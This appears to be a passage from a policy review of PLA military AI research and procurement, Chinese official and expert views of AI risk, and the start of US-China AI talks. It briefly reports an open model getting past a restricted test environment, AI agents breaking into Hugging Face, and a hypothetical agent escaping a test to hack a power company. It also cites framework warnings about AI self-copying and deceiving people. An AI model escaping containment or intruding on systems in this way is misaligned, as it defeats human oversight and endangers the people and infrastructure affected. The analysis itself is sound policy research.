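Mistakes can happen without any enemy action. *PLA Daily* writers and others warn of "information cocoons", in which users see only the information and explanations that an AI system selects. PLA researchers also worry about hallucinations, the false statements that AI models produce, and about errors so unlike human ones that nobody thinks to look for them.

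Wang and colleagues found no PLA articles on making military AI politically reliable, although other parts of the Chinese government regulate AI-generated content about the PLA. They suggest that the PLA may assume its systems will follow the Party line. PLA writers also pay little attention to some dangers often discussed in the West, such as escalation and loss of control over AI.

### How much the journals can prove

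Wang and colleagues found reports from several regions that units were using AI in logistics, as well as many stories about AI in education and simulated training. They found no concrete applications of AI for faster OODA loops or multiagent collaboration, only conceptual discussion in PLA publications.

The paper includes a small update to that finding. In January 2026, Chinese state television reported that researchers at the National University of Defense Technology were testing swarm software on real drones. One operator could reportedly control more than 200 of them as they flew in formation and divided up reconnaissance tasks. The broadcast is evidence of working hardware, but it does not show how a swarm would perform against jamming or enemy fire.

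Other developments show how important AI is to the PLA but not how well it works. In April 2024 the PLA dissolved its Strategic Support Force, which the 2020 report had called one of the most notable steps toward informatization, and created an Information Support Force to run its networks. It gave the new force its own engineering university in June 2025. A military parade in Beijing that September included "unmanned intelligent forces".

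The review team also often had to rely on abstracts or summaries, because many journals do not put full articles online. An abstract usually gives a method and its best result, and may leave out the conditions under which the method fails. The articles were also too new for the team to use citation counts to identify the important ones. The most important limit is that Wang and colleagues do not know whether PLA journals can be used to predict which weapons the PLA will field. They propose comparing the journals with exercises and deployments over time.

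CSET's researchers avoid some of these problems by studying purchases. Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals (notices inviting companies to bid) that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They used language models to help find and translate the requests, then checked a large subset by hand. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), also from CSET, examines 2,857 notices of contracts the PLA had awarded over the same two years.

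| Study | Evidence | What the evidence shows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | More than 100 journal and news articles | What PLA researchers study and worry about | Whether the research leads to fielded systems |
| Probasco and colleagues | More than 9,000 requests for proposals | What the PLA wants to buy | Whether the products worked and units adopted them |
| McFaul and colleagues | 2,857 contract awards | Which suppliers won, and often for how much | Secret contracts, and how units use the products |

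The requests support much of what Wang and colleagues found. The PLA wants software that combines data from many sensors and helps commanders choose targets. Probasco and colleagues think such tools matter especially to the PLA because its leaders do not trust their officers' judgment. In one request, the PLA asked for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles, so it was trying to buy multiagent technology while its journals discussed it in theory.

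They also show interests that are less prominent in the journal review. The PLA asked for software that follows news and social media around the world, predicts political unrest and helps leaders respond. Probasco and colleagues warn that relying heavily on such systems could cause China to misread foreign signals in a crisis. Many other requests were for ways to detect American ships and submarines. A 2021 CSET study of PLA contracts had predicted that China would keep investing in eroding the American advantage in undersea warfare.

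Most of the projects are small. The 2,090 contract awards with a disclosed value were worth $535.5 million in total, or about $256,000 each on average. Delivery times of three to six months were common in the requests. Probasco and colleagues read this as a sign of broad experimentation. *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, an article in The Decoder, reported their view that Beijing is betting that small gains will add up.

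State-owned companies and research institutes with defense ties still dominate the list of top suppliers, but companies that report no state ownership made up nearly three-quarters of the 338 organizations that won at least two contracts. Contracting with these companies lets the PLA use the private AI industry that Beijing's industrial policy supports. Some requests specified DeepSeek models.

Procurement records are better evidence of commitment than journal articles, because the PLA has to spend money and set deadlines when it buys something. But the two CSET studies exclude classified purchases. Probasco and colleagues also withheld references to individual requests, which are no longer online, so outsiders cannot easily check how the researchers interpreted them.

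### Whether AI can make tactical decisions

Wang and colleagues argue that AI will not speed up every part of the OODA loop equally. Existing systems are well suited to finding and classifying objects. Choosing what to do in a confused battle is harder because it requires a "world model," an internal picture of how things behave and what an action would cause. Wang and colleagues' definition includes physics, cause and effect, and judgments about ethics and risk. They wrote that current systems lacked robust world models and still depended on human decisions, except perhaps in simple, clear cases. Automating the rest would probably take a "step change" in AI.

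That judgment describes AI as of late 2025, and its main source on military systems dates from 2024. General-purpose models have improved greatly during 2026, particularly at long tasks on computers, so the judgment may not apply to today's best systems. The swarm test of January 2026 does not settle the matter. Keeping 200 drones in formation and dividing up search tasks is a hard coordination problem, but it does not require the software to judge what an enemy is trying to do or whether an attack is worth the risk.

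Better models would also not solve all of the PLA's own problems. The PLA would still have little combat data for testing the models, and its officers would still have to know when to overrule them. Wang and colleagues warn that if the PLA relies too heavily on brittle systems to approve and carry out tasks, its opponents could exploit the errors.

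## Chinese views of AI risk and the prospects for agreement with the United States

The China Research Center has published little on how Chinese leaders and experts see the dangers of AI, and none of its known publications up to late 2026 is mainly about the subject. *Full Stack* comes closest. It claims that Beijing is not racing to AGI, but this concerns what officials want from AI much more than what they fear. A study of Chinese views of AI risk would fit the center's brief, since RAND asks it to build expertise on China's "internal politics and decisionmaking". The center has put effort into other subjects, including a series of workshops with Brookings on American policy toward Taiwan.

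Other parts of RAND have written more about AI risk and China than the China Research Center has. It is unclear which units produced three of the papers discussed below, so the center's share could be slightly larger than it looks.

### Five problems that AGI could cause

*Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* (Chase and Marcellino, August 2025) examines where the two countries' interests would clash and where they would overlap if either built AGI. The paper probably came from the Center for the Geopolitics of AGI, though the evidence is inconclusive. It covers five problems that Joel Predd, the center's director, and Jim Mitre had set out earlier, and both Chase and Marcellino worked on the center's later PLA study.

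The five problems are:

- Wonder weapons. AGI might suddenly give one country a decisive weapon, for example one that overwhelms the other's cyber defenses. Each side wants to get there first and fears that the other will.
- Shifts in the balance of power. AGI might make one country much stronger without any single new weapon. This also encourages competition.
- Weapons of mass destruction. AI might help people without expert training build them. Both governments would be in danger, so both have a reason to cooperate.
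- Artificial agency. AI systems acting on their own might set off a crisis that neither government wanted.
- Instability. Disruption and fear of falling behind might lead to a war by miscalculation. The rivalry makes this more likely, but both sides want to avoid it.

Chase and Marcellino expect AGI to raise tensions and perhaps the risk of conflict. They also argue that neither country could manage the last three problems alone. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of the paper, they suggest starting with expert working groups, small confidence-building measures and "Track 1.5" dialogues, in which officials and outside experts meet informally.

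Weapons of mass destruction show most clearly why rivals might cooperate. Suppose a small group wants to make a dangerous virus and can use either American or Chinese AI models. As an invented example, each country's models have a 10 percent chance per year of making an attack possible, independently of the other's, and good safeguards cut that to 1 percent. Without safeguards, the chance of at least one attack is 19 percent per year. If only the United States adds safeguards, the chance falls to about 11 percent, nearly all of it from Chinese models. If both countries add them, it falls to about 2 percent.

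Each government therefore benefits from its own safeguards whatever the other does, and benefits further if the other adopts them too. But to agree on safeguards, the two sides would have to discuss what their models can do and how testers got dangerous answers out of them. That information could help a rival's weapons program. Strict safeguards might also make a country's models less attractive to foreign users.

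A separate RAND report, from the Center for the Geopolitics of AGI, gives a less hopeful account of incentives. It uses what it acknowledges is a simplified model of the race to AGI. The model suggests that countries will have reason to speed up until they can coordinate on the basis of "common knowledge" of the global risks. In game theory, something is common knowledge when both sides know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on. American officials who privately think AGI is dangerous might still race if they believe Chinese officials are unworried.

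So it matters what people in China believe. Chase and Marcellino mostly reason from what each country's interests ought to be, which is weak evidence of what its leaders think.

### What PLA writers leave out

Wang and colleagues found little in PLA publications about the spread of weapons of mass destruction, AI systems acting outside human control, political instability or escalation. These topics closely match the problems described in the 2025 paper. The overlap is unsurprising because the two studies share two authors.

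The researchers could not determine why PLA authors avoid these subjects. They offered several possible explanations but did not test them. Different evidence would support each one:

| Possible explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| PLA researchers are not interested or do not appreciate the risks | Units exercise with autonomous systems but practice no way to stop them; officers at unofficial talks have no prepared views |
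| They discuss the risks only in classified or internal journals | Internal papers leak or the PLA releases them later; officers have detailed positions that never appeared in public |
| They leave the subject to civilian safety researchers | PLA rules copy civilian frameworks; military experts sit on civilian standards committees |

The choice of journals may partly explain the silence. The list includes engineering journals such as *Tactical Missile Technology* and *Control Theory and Applications*, and an article on keeping drones in formation would be unlikely to discuss nuclear escalation in any country. Wang and colleagues compare PLA authors with foreign specialists on AI risk, and a comparison with American weapons engineers might have found a smaller gap. But the team also read *PLA Daily*, where officers do write about strategy.

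The silence is also incomplete. Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology warned that autonomous weapons would make a "hegemonic country" more willing to intervene abroad. When Google loosened its limits on military uses of AI, the PLA criticized the decision and warned the United States against "opening Pandora's box". These critics evidently understand how AI could make war more likely, at least when they expect the United States to start it. This is some evidence that ignorance does not explain the silence, but criticism of an opponent is partly propaganda and does not show that the PLA applies the same reasoning to its own weapons.

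Wang and colleagues suggest that the two countries could discuss the missing subjects through backchannels. Such talks would also be a way to test the explanations in the table. In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, Lee (2026) found little sign of anyone arguing for restraint in public PLA doctrine. Lee works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American organization concerned with technological competition.

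### Civilian frameworks and Xi's remarks

Chinese civilian officials have openly discussed the risk of losing control of AI since September 2024, when they released the first AI Safety Governance Framework. Its drafters could not rule out that future AI would acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. In version 2.0, released in September 2025, they added that AI might first make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, according to a Reuters report that AsiaOne republished as *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

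The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's most powerful internet and AI regulator, guided work on the framework, and two bodies under it published the document. Contributors included leading laboratories, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. In the Carnegie Endowment article *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found that version 2.0 has much more on open models, job losses and catastrophic risks than the first version.

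The framework pairs risks with technical countermeasures. For example, it warns that terrorists could use AI to find knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and proposes removing sensitive material from training data. It proposes "circuit breakers" and one-click shutdown to prevent loss of control in extreme situations, and calls for humans to keep the final say at critical stages. It offers much less on flaws that spread from open models, calling only for better assessment of the problem.

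The drafters also created a system for grading risks by how intelligent an AI system is, what it does and how widely people use it. Ten days after the framework came out, the standards committee invited organizations to help turn the grading system into a formal standard.

In May 2026, the Cyberspace Administration and other agencies followed with more specific guidelines, covering AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The guidelines require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behavior, and list "operational loss of control" as a security risk. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July, Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control". He repeated the point on a visit to Washington in September and called on both countries to prevent the misuse of AI.

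Some Chinese scientists go much further than officials in warning about AI. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects their warnings. In one, Andrew Yao, a computer scientist and leading figure in China's AI safety institute, said that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people" and called for attention to existential risks. MIRI campaigns for international limits on AI and chose encouraging examples, so the collection does not show how common such views are.

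### How far public statements show intent

Sheehan and Singer think the framework is mainly for a domestic audience, which would make it less likely to be a show for foreigners. Regulators released version 2.0 during China's cybersecurity week rather than at the UN General Assembly the following week, and version 1.0 led to a draft plan for technical standards within four months. But both versions came with official English translations, and the drafters wrote that the first was meant to promote consensus among governments.

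The framework is not binding, and it covers nearly 30 risks, so the inclusion of any one risk is only weak evidence of its priority. Political control of content has driven most of China's binding AI rules. Sheehan and Singer concluded that Beijing gave development more weight than risk "in both rhetoric and practice", though they thought the detailed technical work might be starting to change that.

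Lee argues that the American debate is about safety versus speed, while the Chinese debate is mostly about Party control versus speed. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on six kinds of AI risk. He began with political security, including fake videos of senior leaders that could cause unrest. He proposed stronger Party leadership and more domestic technology, but not slowing down. The government wants adoption of new AI devices and agents to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030.

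The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, which makes official statements harder to interpret. Xi's phrase "human control" could mean that people can switch off a dangerous system, that the Party decides what AI may say, or both. The two goals overlap, because an AI system that escaped human control would also escape the Party's. A regime that cares mainly about its own power could therefore sincerely want to prevent loss of control.

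Beijing may also be overconfident in its ability to control AI. In an article republished by *The Straits Times* as *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), *New York Times* reporter Lily Kuo wrote that Beijing would likely respond to a rogue AI by shutting it down, blacking out the internet and arresting those responsible. She attributed Chinese doubts about Western warnings partly to this faith in state control. But cutting off China's internet would not stop a system that had already copied itself abroad.

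Chinese officials are also suspicious of who is issuing the warnings. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, called for a coordinated slowdown while describing AI as a race between democratic and authoritarian governments. The Chinese foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering". Lim (2026) writes in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* that Beijing wants an equal role in setting AI standards. When Chinese officials reject an American proposal, it is therefore poor evidence that they dismiss the risk.

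Actions that require some sacrifice would be more informative than any of these statements. For instance, Beijing could delay a leading Chinese model for failing a test for biological weapons knowledge, or require companies to publish the results of such tests. DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for extreme risks but does not publish the results. Lee notes that Chinese developers usually worry more about breaking rules on political content than about these risks, because breaking those rules can threaten their business immediately.

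### Open models and the contest for influence

Open models make this harder, because a developer cannot take one back once people have downloaded it. Daniels and Dohmen compared the two governments' AI action plans and found that both call for developing open models, though in different ways and levels of detail. This was a change for the United States, which had previously relied on closed models. Daniels and Dohmen see open models as a source of soft power, since countries that build on a foreign model may come to depend on the technology around it.

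To counter Chinese influence, they recommend more support for open models in the United States, adjusted export controls and incentives for companies to use permissive licenses. These are sensible ways to win users, but they would also release more powerful models that no government could recall, which raises concerns about weapons of mass destruction. A race to give models away could weaken safeguards that would benefit both countries.

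Recent incidents show that Chinese open models can both pose security risks and help investigate breaches. In August 2026, Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got past a restricted test environment at the UK AI Security Institute. A month earlier, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face had used another Chinese open model, GLM-5.2, to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face found the more restricted American models less useful for the job, AsiaOne reported.

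### The report RAND withdrew

*Stabilizing the U.S.-China Rivalry* (Mazarr, Kerrigan and Lenain), published on October 14, 2025, contains RAND's most detailed proposals for cooperation. It examines Taiwan, the South China Sea, and science and technology. The International Security and Defense Policy Center, part of the National Security Research Division, conducted the research. Peter Richards, a donor who sits on the advisory board of the Global and Emerging Risks division, paid for it. Kerrigan now works mainly on China's approach to AGI, according to RAND.

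The team reviewed past rivalries and analyses of Chinese documents, then asked pairs of American and Chinese scholars to outline what stability might look like on each issue. On technology, it wanted the two countries to limit the most dangerous uses while stepping back from extreme efforts to hold each other back. The main proposals were:

- The United States would state that it does not seek to slow China's general economic development.
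- Each side would warn that interference with laboratories, data centers or chip plants on its territory would bring an immediate and proportional response.
- Both would limit AI-powered cyber operations in peacetime and risky research that makes viruses more dangerous. They would also formalize an understanding between Joe Biden and Xi that AI should not command nuclear weapons.
- They would deepen official talks on AI, which had produced only one major meeting.
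- Later, if relations improved, they would identify specific ways they could lose control of AI and plan how to respond together.

Mazarr and colleagues acknowledged that the United States considers the technology competition stable if it keeps its lead, while China sees that kind of stability as a way to hold it back. They also noted the objection of critics such as former congressman Mike Gallagher, who argued that seeking dialogue instead of containment would encourage Chinese aggression. They replied that firmness and reassurance work together, and pointed to the Cold War, when the United States negotiated with the Soviet Union while competing with it. That precedent supports talking to a rival, but software is much harder to count than the missiles covered by nuclear arms talks.

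Some readers treated the report as a signal of official policy. A Chinese-language blog essay, *兰德公司报告释放战略信号* (2025) ("RAND report sends a strategic signal"), suggested that the report might become a blueprint for Trump's second term. The Japan Times (2025) described similar excitement among progressive commentators online and said they were reading too much into the report. A private gift paid for the study and no government agency commissioned it, which supports the more cautious view.

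RAND then withdrew the report. Its notice, RAND's *Stabilizing the U.S.-China Rivalry* (2025), says only "withdrawn for further review" and was still online in July 2026. The Wire, an Indian news site, wrote that RAND withdrew the report within a couple of days of publication, but RAND gives no date. A general notice, RAND's *Publication Withdrawn*, says that RAND withdraws work in "exceedingly rare cases" to maintain its standards or for other reasons, which leaves the reason for this withdrawal unknown. RAND does not appear to have published a revised version. The proposals can still be judged on their merits, but they should not be cited as RAND's current advice.

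### The talks that began in 2026

Events soon overtook some of the proposals. Hass and Chan noted that before Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, US Treasury officials signaled that the two leaders would discuss AI and "threats from nonstate actors". Chase and Marcellino had expected the two countries' interests to overlap on this kind of shared danger. Trump and Xi agreed to start official talks, the first since May 2024, according to Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). In the same month, a RAND paper proposed five lines of work to keep future cooperation possible, according to a summary in Society Speaks' *Contingency Frameworks for Future U.S.-China Cooperation on AI Assurance and Security* (2026).

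During Xi's visit to Washington in September, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) referred to a dialogue on artificial intelligence. Trump uses "super intelligence" in place of "AI", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), so the American name need not refer to machines far beyond human ability. On November 11, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the dialogue was under way.

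Neither government agreed to slow AI development. Trump had written before the September talks that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". The incident channel is close to what Mazarr and colleagues had wanted, and it came before the general improvement in relations that they thought joint work on loss of control would need. But it is much less than they proposed, because neither side has publicly defined an incident or promised a particular response.

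Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that leaders' support alone produces "a channel rather than a process". Both governments also need agencies that can test models, set thresholds and approve action. For example, if an American AI agent escaped a test and broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials would need to find out quickly whether it was an attack. American officials could call it an accident, but they would first have to confirm that themselves and then give Beijing evidence it could believe.

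Existing military hotlines are a poor precedent for the AI channel. Mazarr and colleagues wrote that the hotlines often do not work and that Beijing tends to cut them off in a crisis. The PLA would also have to know about the AI channel and wait for an answer through it before responding. The PLA's published writing gives little sign that its officers have planned for such an incident.
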